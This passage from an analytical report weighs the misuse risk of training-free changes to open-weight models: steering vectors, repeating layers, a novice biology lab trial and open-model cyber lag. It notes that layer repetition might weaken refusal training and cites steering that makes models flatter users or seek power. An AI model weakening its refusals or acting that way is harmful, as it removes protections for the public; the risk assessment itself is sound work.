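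Venhoff and colleagues also argue that the vectors can't be supplying the answers, because these hybrids steer only about 5% to 12% of tokens and choose from only a handful of vectors. This seems right about the vectors, but the thinking model also determines when to apply them. Where the thinking model would write something different, the base model may well be about to make a mistake. Knowing where to reconsider is a large part of solving a hard problem, and the hybrid gets this information from the thinking model for every question.

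### Where the ability came from

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to what each kind of training can teach. Reinforcement learning works on a model's own attempts, so it can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. It mainly teaches a model when to check a result or set a subgoal, and vectors can trigger those behaviours in the base model because it already has them. Distillation trains a model to copy another model's reasoning, which may include steps that the base model never takes and that vectors therefore can't trigger.

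The best evidence for this comes from the three pairs that share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their thinking models end up with similar scores on MATH500, but their hybrids don't:

| Thinking model | Further training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
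| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

The comparison is harder to interpret for smaller models. On MATH500, the distilled model with 1.5 billion weights scored 93.4% and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 58.6%, but they started from different base models. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their way of fitting vectors may suit distilled models less well.

The table suggests that the base model already had the ability to solve the problems, even if distillation does teach new behaviours. The same base model solves about 82% of MATH500 with vectors fitted to Open-Reasoner-Zero, compared with 66% with vectors fitted to the distilled model. The distilled model may have learned a different way of working that the problems don't require. A base model's best hybrid is therefore the best guide to what it could do with steering, since a poor result with one source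 of vectors is weak evidence of what another source could bring out.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model interrupts its reasoning to try something else, often with the word "Wait". They used Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences in 300 samples of the distilled model's reasoning. The researchers then ran the base model over the same text and averaged its layer-10 activations at roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each of these sentences. They subtracted the average over all the samples to get a steering vector.

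When Ward and colleagues added this vector, which came from the base model, to the distilled model, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding it to the base model had no such effect. The vector has little direct effect on the scores of words like "wait", so it doesn't work simply by raising them. A vector computed from the distilled model's activations also made these words more frequent only in the distilled model, and it pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical). Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that the distilled model uses to start backtracking, but that only the further training connected it to the behaviour.

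This result isn't clearly a case of either eliciting an ability or creating one. The model had the representation before the training but didn't use it, and this vector couldn't make up for the missing connection. The result also agrees with the later hybrid experiments, where the same pair of models recovered none of the gap on average. The two results aren't fully independent, because Venhoff and Neel Nanda worked on both papers.

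The backtracking experiment tested one pair of models and counted words, not correct answers, so it doesn't show a gain in capability. The vector is also only loosely linked to backtracking. Its pattern is often present when the model doesn't backtrack and sometimes absent when it does, and adding random noise to the activations also produced some extra "Wait"s. Ward and colleagues checked whether the vector represents something like uncertainty, but their short account of the work calls the results inconclusive.

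### The need for a finished thinking model

The hybrid is training-free by the usual definition, because the base model's weights never change. But the autoencoder, the vectors and the network that sets the steering strength are all trained, and so is the thinking model, which has to run beside the base model at every token. Building the hybrid takes much more work than amplifying some attention heads, and it requires a thinking model that somebody else has already trained.

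The hybrid adds almost no direct misuse risk, because the thinking models in these experiments are open-weight and anyone who could build the hybrid could download the thinking model and use it directly. With the pair based on Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero, the hybrid requires holding two 32-billion-weight models in memory and scores 95.5% on GSM8K, while the thinking model alone scores 97.2%. Across 27 comparisons, the hybrid beat its thinking model once, by 0.7 points, with the smallest pair.

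The method can't be used with a closed thinking model either, because the classifier needs that model's activations as input. Customers could instead train a base model on the closed model's text output, which is ordinary distillation.

The hybrid would be more useful to a malicious user if the classifier could work from the base model's activations alone, because the user could then share a small file of vectors and a classifier without the thinking model. Venhoff and colleagues don't test this. Their experiment with random positions suggests that steering at the wrong moments would lose most of the gain, but a classifier trained for the purpose might do much better than random.

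A less direct worry is that this work could speed up AI progress. The plain-language summary of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* suggests that the findings point towards cheaper ways to draw out reasoning in base models. A developer who believes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has might look for a cheaper way to get the same result, though the paper doesn't demonstrate any such saving.

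Interpretability contributed more here than in most of the experiments with heads and neurons. The autoencoder's categories determine which vector the hybrid applies, and using random categories instead removed most of the gain. The hybrid would work just as well if the categories were numbered instead of named, so the gain depends more on an interpretability tool than on anyone's understanding of what the tool found. The researchers did not test whether a simpler way of grouping sentences would have worked as well.

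### Vectors trained without a thinking model

Steering vectors can also be trained by reinforcement learning instead of being taken from a finished thinking model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* trains one vector for each layer and keeps all the original weights frozen. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times, each attempt is rewarded if it puts the correct answer in a box, and training adjusts the vectors to make rewarded attempts more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means training about 131,000 numbers (32 layers with 4,096 each) instead of 8 billion.

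On GSM8K, these vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 1.1% to 70.4%, while training all its weights raised it to 76.5%. The version of Llama already trained to follow instructions rose from 66.0% to 87.2% with either method. When trained and tested on the MATH collection, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher with vectors (51.4%) than with full training (44.5%). The researchers suggest that adjusting so few numbers prevented some overfitting.

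A good part of the jump from 1.1% to 70.4% is probably due to formatting rather than a new ability. The bias-only experiments count an answer only if it is in a box, and a base model is unlikely to put it there. In the experiments by Venhoff and colleagues, which used a different prompt and a language model as the grader, the same unmodified Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.6% on GSM8K. Measured from that score, the gain would be about 25 points, which is still large, though the two test set-ups are too different for an exact comparison.

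Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors in the same way and then used interpretability methods to find out what the vectors do. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, including recent competitions, both models they tested with vectors at every layer scored within one percentage point of full training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 42.9% with the vectors and 43.8% with full training, and the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B reached 25.8% and 26.4%.

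The size of the gain depends on how the unmodified model picks its tokens. Qwen scored 14.3% and Llama 11.7% when they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, but 24.8% and 21.5% when they always took the most likely token. Llama's gain from the vectors is therefore either 14 points or 4. The smaller figure is more relevant to misuse, because a user can usually switch to always taking the most likely token without modifying the model's internals.

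Sinii and colleagues also trained single vectors at individual layers. The one at Qwen's last layer mostly raised the probability of starting the answer with the word "To", as in "To solve this". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised the score by 10 to 11 points under both ways of picking tokens, about three quarters of the gain from that vector. An ordinary user who added the word and always took the most likely token would therefore get Qwen to about 35%. This is roughly 8 points below the full set of trained vectors, although the vectors might also score higher with the same way of picking tokens. For Llama, the matching word was "Step", and its effect was smaller.

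Reinforcement learning found the vectors, and later interpretability work showed that a user could get a large part of one vector's effect by adding the word "To". That makes the improvement easier to obtain, since adding a word requires no training or access to the weights. It also makes the vectors look less dangerous, because much of the ability they seemed to unlock was already available without them. But the word "To" doesn't explain everything. A vector at one of Qwen's middle layers reached about 40% alone. The analysis of the second-to-last layer also found a more complicated effect, mostly through the feed-forward network, that favours words about procedure and the symbols that begin comments in computer code.

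Training these vectors takes more skill and computing power than their size suggests. In the experiments by Sinii and colleagues, the model had to write 2,048 attempted solutions for each update, 16 for each of 128 problems. Someone with the equipment and knowledge to do this could train a LoRA adapter, the light form of fine-tuning, on the same problems. In the bias-only experiments, LoRA did better than the vectors in most cases, including all four with the specialist model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

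Using trained vectors is much easier than training them, and some also work on related models. Sinii and colleagues added vectors trained on one model to others in the same family that had the same number of layers and the same size of running sum. The second model improved in 13 of 14 such transfers, typically by about a third as much as it would have with its own vectors. The best transfer, from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-following version, kept 94% of the gain. The worst, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the instruction-following Qwen2.5-7B, made the second model worse. Someone without the means to train vectors could therefore download a set and try it on a model that had none of its own, although they could download a LoRA adapter just as easily. Neither paper tests whether vectors trained on mathematics help with anything else.

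## Running a block of layers twice

In mid-2024, David Noel Ng took an open-weight language model, Qwen2-72B, to the top of a public leaderboard by making it run seven of its 80 layers twice. He worked at home with two gaming graphics cards, didn't train anything, and had no stronger model to copy. He calls the method RYS, for Repeat Your Self.

### The search

Each setting is a pair of numbers (*i*, *j*). The model runs as far as layer *j* − 1, goes back to layer *i*, and continues from there to the end. In a model with nine layers, numbered 0 to 8, the pair (2, 7) gives this path:

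0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8

If a 9-layer model runs layers 2 to 6 twice with the same weights, it makes 14 layer passes instead of 9. An 80-layer model has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 blocks of consecutive layers that could be repeated this way. Including the unmodified model, Ng had 3,241 settings to score.

The tests had to be short because there were so many settings to try. One had 16 hard arithmetic questions, such as cube roots of very large numbers. The model had to answer without writing out any working, and it got partial credit for each correct digit. The other used scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test in which the model reads a dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. The best pair overall was (45, 52), which runs layers 45 to 51 twice and adds about 9% to the layers' computation. Ng released the resulting model as RYS-XLarge.

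### The gain on the leaderboard

RYS-XLarge averaged 44.75 across the six benchmarks on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Ng reports gains of 2.61% on average, 8.16% on MATH (competition mathematics) and 17.72% on MuSR (puzzles told as long stories). The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell by 2.05%. This contradicts Ng's claim in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), posted under the name dnhkng, that performance improved on all the leaderboard's benchmarks.

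These percentages appear to be relative to the starting model's scores. If so, the average rose by about 1.1 points, from roughly 43.6, and MuSR rose by about 3.6 points. MuSR is one of six equally weighted benchmarks, so its gain added about 0.6 points to the average, roughly half of the total increase.

The gain is small but more credible than many in this field, because Ng used arithmetic and emotion questions to choose the setting and never used the leaderboard's tests. A setting that did well on those questions by luck shouldn't also raise scores on six unrelated benchmarks.

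Other developers then trained RYS-XLarge further, and the best resulting model scored 52.08. That is a gain of 7.3 points over RYS-XLarge, more than six times the gain from repeating layers. Some of it may not reflect better ability, since Ng warns that some models on the leaderboard had been trained on the test questions. Even so, ordinary training contributed much more to the model's rise after 2024 than running seven layers twice did.

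### A newer model, and the cost in computation

Ng returned to the method in March 2026 with Qwen3.5-27B, a stronger and smaller model with 64 layers. His post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, describes a much larger search. Besides the single blocks, he tested 3,024 combinations of several blocks and repeated each layer on its own up to eight times. He then trained a small statistical model on 4,411 of his 4,643 measured results and kept the other 232 to check it. He used it to rank two million candidate settings and measured the top 100.

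He also used bigger tests to check the winners. He took 397 of the best settings and scored them again on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotional scenarios. Only four offered the best available score for their cost, and all four repeat a single unbroken block:

| Layers run twice | Extra computation | Change in arithmetic score | Change in emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.56% | +0.018 | +0.095 |
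| 31 to 33 | 4.69% | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | 7.81% | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26 to 33 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 |

The scores appear to run from 0 to 1, so the arithmetic gains are between 1.8 and 2.8 points out of 100. Most of the improvement is in rating emotions, which matters less for most kinds of misuse than improvement in mathematics or science would. The extra memory can be small because the second pass can reuse the stored weights, but it needs more working memory for each token and makes the model slower.

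The larger tests also show how unreliable the small ones were. The best setting raised the two scores by a combined 0.240 on the original 32 questions, but no setting gained more than 0.129 on the new ones. The new questions may be harder to improve on, but luck on the original questions probably explains at least some of the drop. In contrast, repeating only layer 33 raised the emotion score by 0.095 on the larger test, although no single repeated layer had raised it by more than 0.013 on the small one. The four winners' figures may also be somewhat too high, because Ng chose the winners from 397 candidates using the same questions that produced the figures.

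A hobbyist replication has the same weakness, but more seriously. *One Layer, +12%*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes testing all 667 settings of Qwen3-4B on Ng's 32 questions, which took about nine hours on one gaming card. Running layer 21 twice raised the combined score by 11.9% for 2.8% more computation. The author used the same 32 questions to choose this setting and to measure its gain, and acknowledges that the absolute scores are noisy. The highest score came from repeating layers 14 to 35, which include the model's final layers, even though the post says that repeating the final layers should produce garbage. That score is more likely to be chance than a real improvement, and the 11.9% gain may be partly chance too.

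### Early layers or middle layers

Ng found that repeating blocks at the start of the model made it worse and that the useful blocks were in the middle. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a peer-reviewed study, *Layer Duplication in LLMs*. They repeated one attention layer at a time in four small Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights, and scored them on ten tasks from BigBench, a large collection of language tests. Adding one repeat of a layer from the first tenth of the model raised scores by a relative 8.8% on average. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers tended to lower scores.

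Part of the disagreement may come from what each experiment repeated. Eyal and colleagues added copies of a single layer, while the worst damage in searches like Ng's comes from repeating long blocks that begin in the early layers. In the Qwen3-4B replication, repeating layer 2 alone improved the combined score by 3.4%, but repeating long blocks that started that early broke the model.

The scoring also differs. On the BigBench tasks, the model only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others, whereas Ng's arithmetic test required it to write out a number. A damaged model could lose the ability to write sensible text and still rank four options fairly well.

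The early-layer result is weaker than the average suggests, partly because some of the tasks are very small. Repeating the first layer of Pythia-160M once raised the score on one word puzzle from 0.25 to 0.34, which is about eight more right answers out of 86. On another, the gain was three out of 50. The paper also gives the gain on the 86-question task as 7% in one place, but the scores imply 36%. Short checks on two larger models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave relative gains of 8.4% and 6.8%. Eyal and colleagues warn that the improvement isn't consistent across tasks.

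Most of the other evidence suggests that repeating layers near the middle of a model works best. Lys and colleagues, who blended the repeated result with earlier values, found the best blocks roughly 40% to 60% of the way through each model. Chen and colleagues put the best position at about 45% to 60%. Ng's layers 45 to 51 are 56% to 65% of the way through Qwen2-72B, and layer 33 is about halfway through Qwen3.5-27B.

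### Comparisons with other uses of the computation

A repeated block should do better than the original model before anyone calls it useful, but it should also do better than other ways to spend the same computation. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, ran this comparison at Microsoft. If a model has *N* layers and repeats *m* of them, each token costs

*c* = (*N* + *m*) / *N*

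times as much as before. They repeated 9 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, so *c* was 1.25. To choose the block, they scored the candidates on ordinary reasoning text and kept the benchmarks for the final test.

On GSM8K, the school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4%. If the loop had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.06), which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.6%, or three more problems out of 500 (p = 0.74). These results are consistent with a real gain of a point or two, but not with a large one.

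Repetition does less well against a bigger model. Qwen3-14B, which takes about 1.3 times as long to run as the looped Qwen3-8B, scored 80.2% on MATH-500, 3.6 points more than the looped model. On GSM8K it scored 90.2%, and the difference from the looped model could easily be chance. Someone who wants help with hard problems and has enough memory for the larger model would therefore do better with it. Repetition makes most sense for someone whose hardware can't hold a bigger model.

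Sukthanker and Cameron also gave models of three sizes the same further training with and without the loop. This is no longer a training-free change, but it tests whether repetition fails only because the model hasn't been trained with it. The loop raised the average score of the smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, from 44.2% to 48.3%. At 4 and 9 billion weights, it made no significant difference compared with training without the loop, even on hard benchmarks where the models had plenty of room to improve.

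The small model often reached its length limit before finishing an answer. A rule that stops the reasoning early and makes the model answer raised the unlooped version's score from about 44% to 54%, a larger gain than looping gave, with no extra compute per token. When both versions used the rule, the looped one still scored about two points higher, so looping did more than help the model finish.

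Chen and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much a user gains without any search. They chose the position and method for Qwen3-30B in advance, based on what had worked on other models, then tested the model on eight tests of knowledge and common sense. Accuracy rose on all eight, by between 0.19 and 1.14 points, with an average gain of about half a point.

### Why a second pass might help

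Ng proposes that training organises the middle layers into circuits that each carry out a complete operation over several layers. In his view, repeating a whole circuit gives the model another round of reasoning, while repeating only part of one achieves nothing. This fits his results with Qwen2-72B, where repeating single layers did nothing, repeating blocks of about seven layers helped, and repeating longer blocks made the model worse.

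The follow-up fits this account less well. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating layer 33 alone gave 87% of the combined gain from the best eight-layer block. Ng takes this as support for a small core circuit around layers 30 to 34, but the earlier claim was that a circuit works only when all of it runs. If one layer gives most of the benefit, it is hard to tell a circuit from a single layer that helps when repeated.

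A more direct test compares two orders of repetition. If four layers form a unit, then running them as 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4 should work much better than 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, which never repeats the whole sequence. Chen and colleagues tried both orders with their blended version of repetition and found broadly similar quality in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports the opposite. Looping nine layers as a block raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems by 8.7 points, while looping layers one at a time raised it by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. However, the models in that study appear to have been trained with the loop, which could be why the nine layers worked as a block. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about a model like Qwen2-72B, which was trained without looping.

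A model's tolerance for repeated layers may also depend partly on its training history. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that repeating the middle blocks consistently helps models whose developers added layers partway through training, although its main experiments include some training with the loop.

Under the disruption explanation, the second pass could help by damaging whatever was holding the model back. Developers train models to be agreeable and to follow instructions, and some of this training may make their reasoning worse. The drop in the score on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, would fit this, but a general loss of precision would also explain it.

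Sukthanker and Cameron found something similar on a smaller scale. Models that have been through this later training tend to be too confident, and many loops seemed to improve text prediction only because they spread the probability more evenly over the next tokens. A user could get the same effect by raising the temperature in the sampling settings. Sukthanker and Cameron corrected for this when choosing their block, but Ng's search did not. The missing correction probably didn't affect his arithmetic results much if the model always took its most likely token, because spreading the probability more evenly doesn't change which token is most likely.

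Lys and colleagues found that random noise did worse than the real loop, which counts against general disruption as the explanation. But a second pass might disturb one particular mechanism that random noise would miss. Removing layers 45 to 51 instead of repeating them would help test this. If the model also reasons better without them, that would support the disruption explanation, but if it gets worse, the layers were probably doing useful work.

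The answer matters for misuse because developers also use this later training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. If repetition helps by weakening the effects of that training, it might weaken refusals too. The leaderboard doesn't test refusals, so we can't tell from RYS-XLarge's scores whether this happened.

Chen and colleagues have a third explanation, which comes from numerical analysis. They treat a block as one large step along a path. Running the block twice in full takes the model twice as far, and the later layers then receive values they never met in training. Their method takes several smaller steps that cover the original distance. If *g*(*x*) is the block's output for the running sum *x*, and *K* is the number of passes, each pass computes

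*x*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/*K*) *x*ₖ + (1/*K*) *g*(*x*ₖ)

Suppose the running sum is a single number, 8, and the block always halves it. One normal pass gives 4, and two full passes give 2. With *K* = 2, the first pass moves only halfway, from 8 to 6, and the second moves halfway from 6 towards 3, which gives 4.5. Infinitely small steps would follow the smooth path and end at about 4.85. So the two half steps end closer to that value than one normal pass does, and much closer to the normal output than two full passes do.

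It isn't obvious why this should improve the answers. Training fitted the later layers to an input of 4, so 4.85 is more accurate but further from what they were trained on. Chen and colleagues' preferred method mixes the result with the block's normal output. The theory also can't explain RYS-XLarge, which repeats the layers in full. Chen and colleagues found that plain repetition usually harms performance, and that the harm grows with the number of passes. In one test, average accuracy across 16 tasks fell by 17.7 points after six passes. Ng's search may have found one of the rare blocks that can be repeated without harm.

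### Search as a substitute for interpretability

Before the search, Ng had noticed that models can handle text encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. He guessed that the early layers translate the input into a common internal form, the middle layers reason in it, and the late layers translate back. This may have been a good reason to try repeating layers, but the search didn't depend on it. The search covered every block, including those the guess ruled out, and would have found layers 45 to 51 even if the guess had been wrong. The account of circuits came afterwards, to explain which blocks had worked.

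*LLM Neuroanatomy II* later provided better evidence for the three stages. Ng compared the activations of Qwen3.5-27B on four short texts: a fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. In the middle layers, texts with the same content in different languages were more alike (an average similarity of 0.92) than texts in the same language with different content (0.88). Four texts are a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with a common internal form. It appeared in roughly layers 10 to 50, which are mostly the same layers that can be repeated with some benefit.

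If Ng had made this comparison first and searched only within layers 10 to 50, interpretability would have cut the search by more than half, from the 2,080 possible blocks in a 64-layer model to 861. But it wouldn't have identified layer 33. The small statistical model that ranked the untested settings didn't need interpretability. Its only inputs were which layers each setting repeated and how often, yet its ranking of the 232 settings that Ng had kept out of its training agreed closely with the measured ranking (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

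Withholding interpretability findings would have done little to stop Ng, because he needed only the weights, some questions with known answers and enough computing time to test every option. The method now takes less skill to use. His search code is public, and Claude helped write the test program for the Qwen3-4B replication. Users who don't want to run a search can download the four modified versions of Qwen3.5-27B that Ng published.

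The small gains from repeating layers are a reason to think the method carries little misuse risk. Repetition added about one point to Qwen2-72B's leaderboard average and did not clearly improve Qwen3-8B's mathematics, and people who can run a larger model already have a better option. Eyal and colleagues state that their work carries no apparent risks because it uses open datasets and open models, but this is a weaker reason, since openness also lets anyone apply the method.

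## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices, and the step from a better score to real harm

A better test score doesn't help an attacker unless it lets them do something they couldn't do before. For a given attacker, the marginal risk of a technique is a simple difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the technique − expected harm without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain how to apply this to open-weight models. An analyst should first name the attack and the attacker, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The next steps are to look for evidence that the model adds to that risk, ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six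 of them incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the models too. But they judged the added risk from fake sexual images to be considerable, because open image models let people with no special skill make such images of a specific person, and the defences are weak.

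The first of these judgements is now out of date. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 report on the open model GLM-5.3. The model turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

The marginal risk of an internal change is the risk it adds compared with the same attacker using the same open model unmodified. Anything GLM-5.3 can already do is part of the baseline, so only the extra effect of amplifying a head or repeating a layer counts. That effect may depend on the model. A score two points higher could matter in a model that can almost carry out an attack, but it wouldn't matter in GPT-2.

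### The trial

Evidence on what AI help achieves outside benchmarks is scarce because collecting it requires watching people attempt difficult tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Both groups had eight weeks in a biology laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

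Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The group with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have produced a near tie, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

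Other measures suggest the models gave some help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The gap was wider among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% against 62.5%. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

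After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate hindrance, no effect or a doubling, though the estimated probability that AI helps is 85.5%. Hong and colleagues emphasise the upper end of the interval, which makes an effect larger than 2.62 times unlikely for the participants and AI models in the trial.

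The trial used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through. The results don't show what the models of late 2026 would do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst case. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or link the tasks into one project, so the trial left out some of the real difficulties. They were also novices, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model.

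### Why a small gain may not change the outcome

The trial compared having several of the world's best models with having none, which is a far bigger difference than an internal change makes. If 30% of people using only the internet complete a typical task, and the estimate of 1.4 (1.42 before rounding) is exactly right, 42.6% would complete it with AI. If the model also scores 50% on a biology benchmark, and its usefulness is proportional to its score, an internal change that added two points would raise completion to 43.1%. A trial would need about 150,000 people in each group to detect a difference that small.

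The true effect could be smaller still, because much of what held people back wasn't a lack of knowledge in the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

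In one task, though, a more accurate model might have helped, because the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials. But correcting a few answers in every hundred would still leave most of the errors.

Small gains could matter more when an AI system carries out a long task by itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and any mistake ends the attempt. It would finish 3.4% of its attempts (0.9^32). Raising its success rate on each step to 92% would roughly double that, to 6.9%.

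This is probably the best reason to worry about gains that look trivial on a benchmark. However, real steps differ in difficulty, a model can often retry after a mistake, and a two-point gain on a mathematics exam may not help with most steps of a network attack. Losses compound in the same way. If the internal change lowered the model's success rate on each step by two points, it would finish only 1.7% of its attempts.

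### What else the attacker could do

An attacker with the weights has several other options. The simplest is to write a better prompt. In the logic experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, improving the prompt made several times as much difference as changing the attention heads.

They can also let the model work for longer. A Lyptus Research study, described by The Decoder, measured the hacking tasks a model can handle by how long they would take a human. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased that length from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex is closed, but the same approach is available with open models, some of which are very cheap to run. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus is more capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts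 with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

Giving a model tools is another option, since searching the web, running code or checking a result in a database may help it avoid errors that no adjustment to its attention heads would fix. Hong and colleagues expect that easier interfaces and links to automated laboratory equipment could make models more useful than they were in the trial.

Fine-tuning takes more work, but it suits someone with a specific purpose because it can teach the model things it doesn't know. In Han and colleagues' comparison, rescaling attention improved a fine-tuned model only a little. An attacker who has already tried the easier options would probably gain less from an internal change than published results suggest, because those gains are usually measured against an unmodified model with an ordinary prompt.

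Someone who can't run a bigger model or do fine-tuning could still wait for a better model of the same size. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

### How much waiting gains

The open-weight lag is how long open models take to match a level of capability that the best closed models have already reached. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open model 93 days behind as of early December.

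The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. AISI reported in July 2026 that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind on its cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a figure for GLM-5.3 within the 4 to 7 month range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest closed models.

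Someone who waited eight months after the novice trial ended could download a model with roughly the same general ability as the ones its participants had. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 146.7 and GPT-5 150.0. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, eight months after the trial. These scores have wide margins of error and don't measure biology in particular.

We can judge the size of a gain of a few points by converting it into time. Top scores on an Epoch AI benchmark, in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly, rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about five points a month. At that pace, a three-point gain is equivalent to waiting two to three weeks. The equivalent time varies a lot between tests, and could be several months on one where progress is slow.

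An attacker who waits for new models can also modify each one as it comes out, which would give them a constant head start of two and a half weeks. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and the head start would take up about a seventh of a four-month lag. Losing that time would matter to some defenders, but only if the gain carried over to hacking and to the strongest open models. AISI says it made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so its figures probably overstate the lag slightly.

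### What steering costs

The calculations so far assume that the attacker's gain doesn't make the model worse at other tasks. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this assumption for steering vectors in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The vectors targeted seven behaviours, including flattering the user, refusing requests and making things up. For each behaviour, Raj looked for the steering strength that changed it most while keeping the drop in performance on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested that strength on new questions.

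With a limit of one percentage point, the best permitted choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. Only 9 of the other 24 settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings did both.

But the settings chosen under the three-point limit also lowered scores on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, by 10.2 points on average. GSM8K wasn't one of the three benchmarks Raj used to choose the settings. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the test had only 64 questions and 14 of the 56 settings showed a statistically clear drop.

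These vectors were meant to change how a model behaves, so a vector fitted to improve reasoning won't necessarily do the same damage. The reasoning vectors that Venhoff and colleagues used with models trained by reinforcement learning raised GSM8K scores. But Raj's result shows that a setting can look harmless on the tests used to choose it and still damage another ability. An attacker who tuned a change on mathematics problems and then used it for hacking could make the model worse without noticing.

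Bas and Novak found a larger loss of quality. Their steered answers scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers from the same model and GPT-4.1 scored around 80 and 88. These averages seem to include settings where the vector was too strong, so a careful user would lose less. The results for individual behaviours are more informative about misuse. Compared with prompting, steering was best at making the model hallucinate, seek power and flatter the user, and much worse at making it act as a doctor. Someone who wants technical help needs accurate expertise, which is closer to acting as a doctor than to the other behaviours.

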